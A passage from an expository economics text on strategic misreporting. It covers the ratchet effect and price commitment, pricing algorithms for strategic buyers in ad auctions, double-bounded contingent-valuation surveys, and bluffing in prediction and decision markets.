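| Promise a fixed price and keep the promise | 10 | 10 | 5 + 5d | 7.50 |
| No promise, first price reveals the value | 10 − 6d | 10 after a purchase, 4 after a refusal | 5 + 4d | 7.00 |
| No promise, first price that everyone accepts | 4 | 10 | 4 + 5d | 6.50 |

Without commitment, the seller loses exactly d, which is 0.50 in the last column. The buyer gains 1.50 on average, more than the seller loses, because a low-value buyer now gets the service in the second period instead of never.

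A high-value buyer loses more by being honest when the relationship is longer. With three periods, a high-value buyer who reveals their value gives up a discount of 6 twice, so the limit on the first price is 10 − 6(d + d²). At d = 0.7 this is 2.86, which a low-value buyer would also accept. If the relationship never ends, the limit is 10 − 6d/(1 − d), which falls to 4 when d is only 0.5.

### What the seller has to promise

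The committed seller's promise is hard to keep. When a buyer refuses to pay 10 in the first period, the seller knows that the buyer values the service at 4 and would certainly pay that price in the second period. The seller must still charge 10 then, even though it will earn nothing.

Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, prove that if the buyer and a committed seller are equally patient, the seller can't earn more by making prices respond to the buyer's answers than by charging the single best price every round. Any schedule of prices amounts to a menu of total quantities and total payments, and buyers with higher values choose larger quantities. The seller's expected revenue is then a weighted sum, over different prices p, of p × (the chance that the buyer's value is at least p). The weights add up to at most the discounted number of rounds,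 so the seller does best to put all the weight on the price that makes this product largest, which means charging that price every round.

The seller can earn the same revenue with what Vanunts and Drutsa call a "big deal", in which the buyer pays for everything in the first round or gets nothing. In the example with d = 0.5, the seller would ask for 15 up front and provide the second period's service free.

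The result changes when one side is more patient than the other. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is still 0.5, but the seller needs cash and has a discount factor of 0.2. A fixed price of 10 is now worth 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 to the seller. The big deal is still worth 7.50, because the buyer pays in advance and discounts the future by 0.5 rather than 0.2.

If instead the seller is perfectly patient and the buyer's discount factor is 0.5, a fixed price of 10 brings in 10 on average. Charging 7 first and then 10 or 4, as an uncommitted seller would have done anyway, brings in ½ × (7 + 10) + ½ × 4 = 10.50. The seller gives an impatient buyer a small discount at first in return for information that it can use later. In this example, doing so earns the seller more than the fixed price whenever its discount factor is more than one and a half times the buyer's.

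### From factory targets to rented goods

In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar traces the ratchet effect to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s onwards. If a factory met or beat its target, the planners raised the target for later years, so the manager had a reason not to do too well.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager's trade-off between a bonus now and harder targets later. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for every unit above target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway towards actual output. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by a half, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost bonuses are worth 0.45 + 0.2025 + … ≈ 0.82 today, so the manager's net reward for the extra unit is about 0.18.

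In Weitzman's model, the planner follows a fixed rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) objected in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that real planners seldom bind themselves to a rule. They treated the planner as a player who chooses the best scheme for each period, given what the firm has done so far. The firm in their model has either high or low productivity and works for two periods. In each period, the planner offers a lump sum and a bonus per unit of output.

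They first solved the one-period problem, in which the best bonus is lower than the social value of an extra unit because a higher bonus also leaves more profit with a productive firm, which the planner would rather not pay for. If the planner thinks the firm is more likely to be unproductive, it sets a higher bonus, and a productive firm earns more profit. A productive firm therefore gains by appearing unproductive before the planner sets the second scheme.

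To overcome this, the planner may offer a first-period scheme that would be a mistake if there were no second period. Freixas and colleagues show that the scheme's bonus should usually be higher than the best bonus for a single period. The first price of 7 in the example above is the same kind of concession, since the best price for a single period is 10.

Models with only two types of firm or buyer may make the problem look too easy. Laffont and Tirole (1988) used a continuous range of types and found more *pooling*, in which different types give the same answer and the questioner can't tell them apart. They also argued that lack of commitment is common well outside government planning, because contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency. When a contract leaves one side discretion, that side can later use what the other has revealed.

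Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, returned to a buyer and a seller and asked whether it matters if the seller rents the good out each period or sells it outright. According to Liang's lecture notes on *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, an uncommitted seller who knows the buyer's identity earns less from renting than from selling, and less from either than a committed seller would. Extending the example to three periods with d = 0.7 gives these figures:

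| Arrangement | What happens | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, rental or sale | Price of 10 per period throughout | 10.95 |
| No commitment, outright sale | High-value buyer pays 14.76 at once; low-value buyer pays 6.80 in the second period | 9.76 |
| No commitment, rental | Everyone pays 4 in the first period; the revealing price comes only in the second | 9.46 |

A renter has to worry about every later payment, but a buyer who owns the good has no more payments to make, so the seller can't exploit what the purchase revealed. The difference appears only with three or more periods. In the two-period example, renting and selling both bring in 7.

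Liang's notes also cover two remedies. If the parties sign a long-term rental contract but can't rule out renegotiating it by mutual consent, the seller earns as much as from an uncommitted sale, or 9.76 here. If buyers are anonymous, so that the seller can't connect today's answer with yesterday's, renting brings in the full 10.95 without any promise, because the seller can't recognise high-value buyers and charge them more later for having bought. The seller therefore has a reason to want less information about its customers, provided they believe it really lacks that information.

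### Algorithms that learn a price from refusals

So far the seller has known how likely each value is. Advertising exchanges, which auction ad space each time someone opens a web page, often don't. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that many of these auctions attract only one bidder. Under the second-price rule, a lone bidder who wins pays the minimum price, so that price works as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may face thousands of such offers a day, which gives the exchange many chances to learn how likely each value is.

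The usual measure of a learning algorithm is *regret*, the difference between what the algorithm earned and what the best fixed price would have earned against the same answers. Regret is a poor measure when the buyer answers strategically. For example, if an advertisement is worth 0.80 to a buyer who refuses every price above 0.10, a standard algorithm soon learns to charge just under 0.10. Its regret is close to zero because no higher price would have sold anything, yet it earns about 0.70 a round less than it could have if the buyer had answered truthfully.

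Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an *honest* buyer. If the value v is the same in every round, this *strategic regret* after T rounds is

Tv − (total revenue).

The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer then picks the plan of answers that is best for the buyer. A good algorithm's strategic regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero whatever the buyer's value.

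No algorithm can achieve this against a perfectly patient buyer. By the logic of the revelation principle, the whole algorithm is equivalent to a single sealed report. Amin and colleagues show that whatever rules a seller applies to such a report, there is some value between 0 and 1 at which the seller collects well short of the full value. Their lower bound on regret is T_γ/12, where γ is the buyer's discount factor per round and T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … is the buyer's effective horizon, the number of full-value rounds that the future is worth to them. Without discounting, T_γ equals the number of rounds, T, so over 10,000 rounds the seller loses at least 833 against some buyer, and the loss grows in proportion to T.

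If γ is 0.9, however, T_γ is only about 10, and the lower bound is less than 1. The buyer would have to refuse many good offers before the price came down, and by then the savings would be worth little to them. The seller doesn't discount future revenue in this model, so it can wait. Amin and colleagues think this imbalance is realistic in online advertising. An advertiser wants to reach people who looked at its product yesterday, or to fill seats before a film leaves the cinema, and an advertisement shown much later is almost worthless.

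Their simplest algorithm, called Monotone, starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, about 1% when there are 10,000 rounds. Once the buyer accepts, the price never changes again. The table shows how buyers who value the item at 0.50 would respond. The best possible total for the seller is 5,000.

| Buyer | Refusals before first purchase | Price from then on | Strategic regret |
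|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 0.498 | 52 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.9 | 79 | 0.456 | 480 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.99 | 139 | 0.251 | 2,527 |

The strategic buyers keep refusing until the next 1% cut is no longer worth the wait. The impatient one refuses only nine more times than an honest buyer would. The patient one waits until the price has fallen to about half the item's value. Amin and colleagues prove that Monotone's regret grows at most in proportion to T_γ√T, so it works well over long periods if the buyer's horizon is short.

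An advertiser may also value each page view differently. For this case, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm that alternates between trying out every price and charging the one that earned the most in the trial. A buyer can gain by lying only during the trials. Longer trials give the seller a better estimate and make lying less worthwhile, because the buyer has to pass up more good offers before it benefits. The seller therefore runs longer trials than it would need with honest buyers, which leaves fewer rounds to use what it has learned.

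### Making a refusal expensive

Monotone is slow because it approaches the buyer's value from above in tiny steps. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that if an algorithm only lowers its price until the first purchase, its regret grows at least in proportion to √T, even if the buyer is honest. A binary search would find an honest buyer's value much faster, but a strategic buyer could refuse the first price of 0.50 and never be offered a higher one.

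Mohri and Muñoz Medina start from a fast search that Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton designed for honest buyers in 2003, and add a penalty for refusing. Their algorithm works like this:

1. It begins with the range from 0 to 1 and a step of ½.
2. It raises the price one step at a time from the bottom of the range until the buyer refuses.
3. It repeats the refused price until the buyer has refused it r times in all. This is the penalty.
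4. The new range lies between the last accepted price and the refused one. The algorithm squares the step, so that ½ becomes ¼, then 1/16, then 1/256, and returns to step 2.
5. When the range is narrower than 1/T, it charges the price at the bottom for all the remaining rounds.

An honest buyer with a value of 0.70 accepts a price of 0.50 and refuses 1. In the next phase, the buyer refuses 0.75. The buyer then accepts 0.5625, 0.625 and 0.6875 and refuses 0.75 again, which narrows the value to a range of about 0.06. The seller needs at most six such phases for a million rounds, and an honest buyer refuses at most one price in each.

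The penalty works because a buyer who wants a lower price must first go without the item for r rounds. At γ = 0.9 and r = 50, anything the buyer gains after the penalty is worth about half a per cent of its undiscounted value. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound implies that the buyer falsely refuses a price only if it is within about 0.05 of the item's value. But an honest buyer who refuses a price faces the same penalty, and the seller earns nothing during it, so a larger r makes lying rarer but loses the seller more revenue after each honest refusal.

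The best r also depends on γ, so the seller needs to know roughly how patient the buyer could be. If the seller knows an upper limit on γ, the regret grows at most in proportion to T_γ log T log log T.

In *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, Drutsa (2017) studies algorithms for a seller who doesn't know how long the buyer will stay. Penalties alone aren't enough in this setting. If the algorithm treats every refused price as a permanent ceiling, some buyers can refuse a few times at the start, accept the penalties, and pay too little forever. Regret then grows in proportion to T.

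The remedy is to let the price rise again. An algorithm called PRRFES never offers a price below one the buyer has already accepted. After a refusal and its penalty, it returns to the last accepted price for a while, then climbs in smaller steps, going past the refused price if the buyer keeps buying. Its regret grows only in proportion to log log T. Kleinberg and Leighton had shown that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly, even with an honest buyer, so for a buyer with a given discount factor, strategic behaviour no longer affects how fast regret grows.

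Here is what the guarantees allow for a value of 0.50, γ = 0.9 and a million rounds, in which an ideal seller would earn 500,000:

| Algorithm | Regret grows at most like | Largest possible regret in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | T_γ√T | about 20,700 |
| Fast search with penalties | T_γ log T log log T | about 850 |
| PRRFES | log log T, for a given γ | about 117 |

These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller. Mohri and Muñoz Medina found a tighter limit for Monotone when the seller knows γ, but in their simulations the fast search with penalties still lost far less than Monotone, whether or not the seller knew γ.

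Drutsa also constructs a version of PRRFES that never lowers its price. It starts at 0 and raises the price a step after each purchase. A buyer with a value of 0.70 who is paying 0.6875 and expects 0.75 next will refuse 0.6875, even though it is below their value, to stop the increase. The algorithm treats the refusal as a signal to go no higher, applies the penalty, and then holds the price for a time. So the seller can learn the buyer's value without truthful answers, as long as it can predict how a strategic buyer will answer. The algorithm would fail with an honest buyer with a value of 0.70, who would buy at 0 and at 0.50, face a price of 1, and never buy again, because the price can't fall. Drutsa's guarantee for this version applies to buyers with a discount factor above about 0.62.

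All these results assume that the buyer knows the algorithm and that the seller sticks to it. The penalty is the hardest part to stick to, because after a refusal the seller has to keep quoting a price that it expects the buyer to turn down, even though a lower price might sell at once. A seller who gives in early teaches the buyer that refusing brings little penalty. A computer program that the seller can't easily override may help, but only if buyers believe that nobody will replace it.

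### Workers, managers and advertisers who hold back

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the ratchet effect in a laboratory labour market. Workers on performance pay know something about their own productivity that the firm doesn't, and a firm that sees high output can demand more or pay less in the next period. When firms and workers had no alternative partners, workers held back output substantially, as the theory predicts, but competition nearly eliminated the effect.

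Competition can have the same effect on prices. If a second seller could offer the service in the second period, the first could no longer charge 10 to a buyer who had revealed a value of 10, because the rival would undercut it. The buyer could then accept a good first price without fear of a higher one later. This protection is missing on an exchange where an advertiser is the only bidder, and in a factory with a single planner.

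The field evidence is harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, studied whether targets based on past performance weaken senior managers' incentives. They used a dynamic model to show that earlier tests can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none, and proposed a better test. A naive test could go wrong because a manager whose results fall after an unusually good year and a rise in the target may be holding back, or may just have been lucky in the good year.

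Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina both cite a 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, which found that bidders in search-advertising auctions behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue. But several advertisers compete in those auctions, and a bidder may shade a bid to beat current rivals without considering future minimum prices. The states' complaint against Google alleges a pricing practice that would give advertisers a reason to consider those future prices, but the allegation doesn't show how advertisers responded. A more direct test would be to tell some advertisers, truthfully, that their bids will never affect their own future minimum prices, and see whether they bid more than the others.

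## Surveys that ask a second question about willingness to pay

Governments often need to know what people would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner air or the survival of an endangered species. Officials use these estimates to compare the costs and benefits of regulations, and courts admit them as evidence of the damage from oil spills. The usual method, *contingent valuation*, describes a project in a survey and asks people whether they would pay a given price for it. A respondent who hears a second price may act like the buyer who refuses one price in the hope of a lower one, even though the interviewer has nothing to sell and will probably never meet the respondent again.

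### Why interviewers ask twice

Early surveys asked people how much they would pay. Many couldn't say, or first wanted to know what the project would cost, so researchers began asking for a yes or no to a stated price. In *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, Hanemann and Kanninen attribute the growing interest in the statistics of such surveys mainly to this change.

A "yes" to $50 shows only that the project is worth at least $50 to the respondent. In the *double-bounded* format, the interviewer goes on to ask about $100 after a "yes" or $25 after a "no". The two answers together place the respondent's value in one of four ranges. If G(x) is the share of people who value the project at less than x, the expected shares of respondents in the four ranges are:

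- no to both prices: G(25)
- no to $50, yes to $25: G(50) − G(25)
- yes to $50, no to $100: G(100) − G(50)
- yes to both prices: 1 − G(100)

Researchers then look for the curve G that makes the answers they received most likely.

Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, proved that the second answer makes estimates more precise in large samples. Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2002), in *One and One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, give values of a common measure of a survey's information, assuming a logistic curve and the best possible prices. The measure is 0.051N²/β² with one question and 0.287N²/β² with two, where N is the number of respondents and β is how sharply support falls as the price rises. Because the measure grows with N², a survey with one question needs about 2.4 times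 as many respondents to provide the same information.

The calculation assumes that both answers reflect the same value. Trudy Ann Cameron and John Quiggin tested this in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* (1994). They found that the values implied by the two answers were highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical could badly distort the results. In a 1998 reply with the same title, they reported a programming error in the conventional model they had used for comparison. Correcting it changed that model's results, but they maintained that the conventional method can mislead if people's values shift between questions.

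A simple check doesn't depend on any such model. Suppose 60% of people accept $50 when it is the first price they hear, and 40% accept $100 when that is the first price. Anyone who would pay $100 would also pay $50, so two-thirds of those who have accepted $50 should go on to accept $100. Cooper and colleagues made this comparison using a survey of visitors to a Sicilian nature reserve. For most prices, people who had already accepted a lower price were less likely to say yes than people who heard the price first. In the example, this would mean that fewer than 40% of those who had accepted $50 went on to accept $100, instead of two-thirds.

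### When a single question gets an honest answer

Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina explain such answers as reasonable behaviour by people who want to influence a decision. Their draft appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), and Carson and Groves published the final version in 2007. They begin with the single yes-or-no question because Gibbard's theorem on voting does not rule out honest answers when there are only two possible outcomes.

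Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, reduce the argument to four conditions, which together make honesty a dominant strategy:

- Respondents care about the outcome.
- The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
- The question is a yes or no to a single project.
- More "yes" answers never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

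The proof compares a false answer with a true one. The false answer changes the respondent's expected utility by

[P(false answer) − P(true answer)] × (U₁ − U₀),

where P is the chance that the project goes ahead, U₁ is the respondent's utility with the project and U₀ is their utility without it. Take a respondent who values the project at $60. At a cost of $50 they want it, and a false "no" can only make it less likely. At $100 they don't want it, and a false "yes" can only make it more likely. The other respondents' answers don't matter, and the survey need not be a binding vote.

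People may answer dishonestly if the authority can't make them pay. When a charity asks whether people would contribute $50, a "yes" encourages it to start raising funds, and the respondent can later let others pay. Shoppers also have a reason to say they would buy a new product, since they can decide later whether they want it. Carson, Groves and Machina point out that surveys overstate real behaviour mostly in these two situations.

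People may also answer dishonestly if a "no" leads to another offer. In many American school districts, a board that loses a vote on a tax increase can then propose only a smaller one. A voter who likes the first proposal may reject it to get a second one they like better.

Respondents also have to believe that their answers may influence a decision they care about. Carson and Groves call a question *consequential* if respondents believe this. If their answers can't influence such a decision, every answer has the same effect on them. They may well tell the truth, but they have no incentive to, so economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say.

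### What a second price tells the respondent

When the interviewer asks about a second price, respondents learn that the same project might be available at two prices. They usually don't expect the second price, so they can't choose their first answer in order to get it. But seeing the second price may change what they believe about the project.

If the respondent with a value of $60 hears $50 and then $100, they will honestly answer "no" to $100 under nearly every belief. Other starting prices make it easier to tell the beliefs apart. In the table, the second price is always $50, which this respondent would accept if they heard it first. The last three rows give explanations that involve no strategy.

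| What the respondent thinks or feels | Asked about $25, then $50 | Asked about $100, then $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 is the real cost | Yes | Yes |
| The cost is uncertain and averages $50 | No, if avoiding the risk is worth more than $10 | Same |
| The price is negotiable | No, to get it for $25 | No, to be offered less |
| The real cost is halfway between the two prices | Yes (cost $37.50) | No (cost $75) |
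| A different price means a different project | Yes (a better one) | No, if the cheaper version is worth less than $50 |
| Anchoring: the first price pulls their own value halfway towards it | No (value $42.50) | Yes (value $80) |
| Framing: anything above the first price feels like a loss | No, if each extra dollar feels like more than $1.40 | Yes |
| Annoyance at a higher price after agreeing to a lower one | No | Yes |

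The respondent doesn't need to be very optimistic to bargain. They gain $10 if the project goes ahead at $50 and $35 if it goes ahead at $25, so saying "no" is better if it raises the chance of the $25 version by more than two-sevenths as much as a "yes" would raise the chance of the $50 version.

Carson, Groves and Machina say that people in focus groups often worry that a lower price means an inferior project. They know of no evidence that many people take a higher price to mean a better one.

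The economist J. R. DeShazo proposed the framing explanation. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, respondents treat the first price as a reference point and are averse to losses relative to it. Cooper and colleagues themselves suggest the last explanation, that people may feel exploited when a "yes" brings a higher price.

### Telling strategy from psychology

When people refuse a higher second price, it is hard to tell why, because bargaining, anchoring, framing and annoyance all predict refusal. A lower second price is a better test. Respondents who are bargaining, averaging the two prices or expecting an inferior project should then say "no" too often, whereas those who anchor on the first price should say "yes" too often. Framing and annoyance should have no effect when the price falls, although some people may be annoyed simply at being asked again.

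Carson and Groves (2011) argue in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* that anchoring can also be a reasonable inference. Someone who knows little about a project may sensibly treat the first price as a clue to its real cost. If the price then falls from $100 to $50, they would expect to pay more than $50 and might refuse. If the first price had instead changed how much they valued the project, they would accept. Both kinds of anchoring make people refuse a rise from $25 to $50, so only responses to a falling price can distinguish them.

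The evidence from falling prices is mixed. Carson, Groves and Machina report that surveys produce too many respondents who refuse both prices, and that adding the second answers usually lowers the estimated value. They consider this strong support for their account. The Sicilian survey provides contrary evidence. Cooper and colleagues asked about 400 visitors in the usual double-bounded way whether they would pay to enter the reserve. They told about 400 others beforehand that the price would lie within a certain range, asked first about one end of the range, chosen at random, and asked about the other end only if the first answer left it open. Someone who refused the lower price, for example, was not asked about the higher one.

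| Answers used | Average value, no warning | Average value, range announced |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 9,167 lire (281) | 8,816 lire (691) |
| All answers | 7,954 lire (798) | 8,313 lire (422) |
| All except answers to a higher second price | 9,192 lire (808) | 8,903 lire (419) |
| All except answers to a lower second price | 7,591 lire (945) | 8,418 lire (482) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, and 1,600 lire were worth about a dollar.

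Among visitors who got no warning, adding the answers to a lower second price left average willingness to pay almost unchanged, while adding the answers to a higher one lowered it by about a sixth. Framing and annoyance would produce this pattern, but bargaining would not. However, the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain much of the difference. The second price also usually differed from the first by only 1,000 lire (about 60 cents), which is too little to suggest a different project. Entry was free at the time, so visitors who suspected that the survey might lead to a charge had a reason to understate their value from the first question on.

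Announcing the range seems to have helped. The second answers reduced the standard error, as they should, but in the double-bounded version they nearly tripled it. In theory, the new format provides 68% of the information gained by moving from one question to two.

The announcement's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because Cooper and colleagues expected it to discourage bargaining, prevent false beliefs about cost and soften the feeling of loss. They also acknowledge that the double-bounded figures may look worse partly because the statistical model fitted them badly. The announcement didn't remove the inconsistency entirely, since people who had accepted the lower price were still too reluctant to accept the higher one. It may even let people steer the second question, because a visitor who hears the top of the range first can guess that a "no" will bring the bottom.

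Some wrong answers are neither strategic nor the result of framing. Carson and Groves cite a laboratory study in which the experimenter told subjects what the good was worth to them, so misreports would be visible. About half answered truthfully, 41% understated their value, and 12% overstated it. Statistical models can allow for some of these errors. Alberini, Kanninen and Carson (1997), in *Modeling Response Incentive Effects in Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Data*, include both random errors and a systematic shift in value between the two questions. Such a model can measure the shift, but bargaining and annoyance could produce shifts of the same size, so the size alone doesn't identify the cause.

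### Whether it matters that answers count

Vossler and colleagues tested how consequences affect people's answers in Quebec, using real projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. Each participant voted yes or no on 12 projects, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars.

In the most transparent version, a die roll picked one of the 12 projects, and the chance that it went ahead equalled the share of "yes" votes. In a group of 20, one more "yes" would raise that chance by five percentage points. If the project went ahead, everyone paid. A second version used an equivalent rule that made it less obvious that each vote was independent of the others, and a third didn't reveal the rule. In the fourth, nobody paid, and participants knew only that policymakers would see the results.

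The three versions with real payments gave statistically indistinguishable estimates of what people would pay. The unpaid survey gave a different estimate, but the difference disappeared when Vossler and colleagues counted only participants who thought their answers had more than a "weak" chance of influencing policy.

This fits Carson and Groves's theory, but the researchers measured that belief instead of assigning it at random, so people who trust policymakers to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't. Leaving out the sceptics also shrinks the sample, which makes a real difference easier to miss.

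Other experimenters have varied the consequences directly. In a 2004 study by Carson, Groves and John List, subjects voted on a public good and knew the chance that the vote would bind them. The share of "yes" votes was the same at every chance above zero, but too high at zero. In a 1998 experiment by Cummings and Osborne-Taylor, however, stated values kept falling as the chance rose from zero to one. Carson, Groves and Machina attribute this to the project, which was to give booklets on toxic hazards to poor people in New Mexico. Subjects in Georgia may have thought that the researchers were testing the prospects for a fundraising campaign, which would give the subjects a reason to promise too much. This explanation is plausible, but Carson, Groves and Machina offered it after seeing the result.

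The Quebec participants saw all their questions in advance, and their answers didn't affect which ones came next. Vossler and colleagues prove that honesty remains a dominant strategy in such a series if at most one project can go ahead, each project matches one possible policy, and a vote on one project doesn't affect the chances of any other. A double-bounded question is likely to break the last condition, because a respondent may well think that refusing the project at $100 makes it more likely to go ahead at $50.

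### What researchers recommend

In 1993, a panel of economists advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended a single yes-or-no question, framed as a vote. Carson and Groves agree that this format has the best incentives when its conditions hold, but they don't think it is always the best choice. The single question needs large samples and careful testing of prices, and a researcher may learn more from a format with known distortions. The double-bounded format gives more precise estimates, but they are probably too low. If respondents aren't told about the second question in advance, a researcher can partly avoid this trade-off by also reporting the estimate from the first answers alone.

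Vossler and colleagues conclude that surveys need to convince respondents that their answers count. Carson and Groves add that the project and its price must be believable, because people who doubt the stated price will answer based on the price they expect. Carson and Groves are also wary of scripts that try to reduce false "yes" answers by telling respondents that other people lie in surveys. A respondent who hears this might conclude that the project is worse than it sounds, or that others will avoid paying.

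Acting on only one answer, drawn at random, as experimenters do with paid price lists, could in principle lead respondents to treat each question as if it were the only one. Carson and Groves doubt this would work in an ordinary survey, because respondents may not believe an agency would collect their answers and then ignore most of them.

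## Forecasters who report probabilities more than once

Unlike survey answers about what a cleaner river is worth to someone, forecasts can be checked against what later happens, so the organiser can pay forecasters according to their accuracy. With the right payment, a forecaster who reports only once does best to state the probability they believe. But a forecaster who can report again after seeing others respond may earn more by misleading them first. Forecasters may also care how their forecasts are used.

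### Paying for a single probability

The two best-known proper scoring rules are the quadratic and the logarithmic. The logarithmic score is log r, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happens. The quadratic score is 2r minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. A forecaster who states a 70% chance of rain gets a quadratic score of 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it doesn't. The table gives the average scores of a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%.

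| Stated chance of rain | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.56 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.50 | −0.765 |

Honest reports give the best average score under both rules, but small errors reduce it only slightly. Under the quadratic rule, the average loss is twice the square of the error, so an error of 10 percentage points loses 0.02 and one of 20 points loses 0.08. The logarithmic rule has a much larger penalty for false certainty, and the penalty is unlimited if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

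### Paying each forecaster for the improvement

An organiser who scored ten forecasters separately might pay ten times for the same information. The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* avoids this by using a single public probability that anyone may change. A forecaster who changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. Suppose the scores are logarithmic and multiplied by $100, and a forecaster raises the chance of rain from 50% to 70%. They gain $33.65 if it rains and lose $51.08 if it doesn't. If the chance really is 70%, they gain $8.23 on average.

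Each forecaster pays the amount that the previous forecaster receives for the old probability, so these payments cancel. The organiser pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last. If the first probability is 50%, the organiser pays at most $69.31, however many people take part. Organisers can run the same scheme as a market by selling shares that pay $1 if the event happens, at a price that rises as people buy.

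Forecasters who will never report again have no reason to lie, because they can't change the score they pay for the old probability. A forecaster who plans to report again may be able to change that score. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies this with a game in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Each has some private information, and both know how it relates to the event. Alice's second report is honest and uses everything she has learned from Bob, so the final probability reflects what both of them know. The organiser's average total payment is therefore fixed, and anything extra that Alice earns comes from Bob.

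### When Alice does best to report at once

In one of their examples, a factory has made a batch of products from either good or bad materials. Each product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Alice and Bob each own a product from the batch. Their observations are independent given the quality of the materials, but both are evidence about that quality, so their information partly overlaps.

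When forecasters have overlapping information, the first to report earns the most. Suppose good and bad materials are equally likely, and Alice and Bob each have a test that is right 80% of the time. With scores multiplied by $100, the first to report earns $19.27 on average and the second earns $12.65, so Alice loses money by letting Bob report first.

She also loses by bluffing, even if Bob believes her. Suppose her test indicates good materials, but she reports a 20% chance of them instead of 80%. She can expect to lose $63.90 on that report and to win back only $56.04 by correcting the probability after Bob reports. Chen and colleagues prove that when information overlaps in this way, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium, including in games with more forecasters and rounds.

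### When she gains by bluffing or waiting

The result reverses when people hold independent pieces of information that together determine the event, as votes determine an election. In the simplest case, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether both coins came up heads. The published probability starts at 25%. If Alice reports honestly, she changes it to 50% after tossing heads and to 0% after tossing tails.

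If Alice has tails and says so, she earns $28.77. If she pretends to have heads by reporting 50%, she knows she will lose $40.55 on that report, because the event can't happen. But if Bob has heads and believes her, he raises the probability to 100%. Alice then lowers it to 0%, and the logarithmic rule gives her an unlimited amount at Bob's expense. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, because if Bob trusted Alice completely, she would have an incentive to deceive him.

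Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for the case in which Alice's first report must be either honest or a claim to have heads. When she has tails, she claims heads one time in three. Her claims of heads are then true 75% of the time, so Bob reports 75% if he has heads. If Alice was bluffing, she earns $138.63 by correcting his 75% to 0%, and she gets this chance half the time. The false claim itself loses her $40.55, so bluffing earns her ½ × $138.63 − $40.55 = $28.77 on average, the same as honesty.

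Alice would do even better to wait. If she leaves the probability at 25%, Bob reports a probability based on his own coin, and Alice then knows the answer and reports it.

| Alice's plan | Alice's average earnings | Bob's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest at once, and Bob believes her | $21.58 | $34.66 |
| Bluffs one time in three with tails, and Bob allows for it | $28.77 | $27.47 |
| Waits until Bob has reported | $34.66 | $21.58 |

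Seeing one coin gives little information about whether both are heads, but seeing both settles it, so most of the money goes to the person whose report combines the two. Chen and colleagues prove that with independent information of this kind, Bob earns least when Alice does nothing at first. If people can always report again, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of reports, because the second-to-last person would rather bluff and report again later.

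Their remedy is to pay less for later reports. If the organiser halved the payment for Alice's second report in the coin game, she would bluff with tails only one time in fifteen instead of one in three. Some bluffing may remain, but they prove that the published probability approaches the fully informed one exponentially fast. However, someone who learns something new late in the process also earns less for reporting it. An organiser also may not know whether the discount is necessary, since many real questions involve information that partly overlaps and partly fits together.

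### Forecasts that decide which option gets tried

Companies often ask for forecasts to help them choose between options, but then see only how the chosen option turns out. Hanson suggested running a market for each option and cancelling the bets on the options not chosen. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this can reward lying, because a forecaster who influences the choice also influences which forecast gets scored.

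*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The published forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast did not change. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns 2/9 on average under the quadratic rule for correcting the solar forecast, but the company has picked the worse option.

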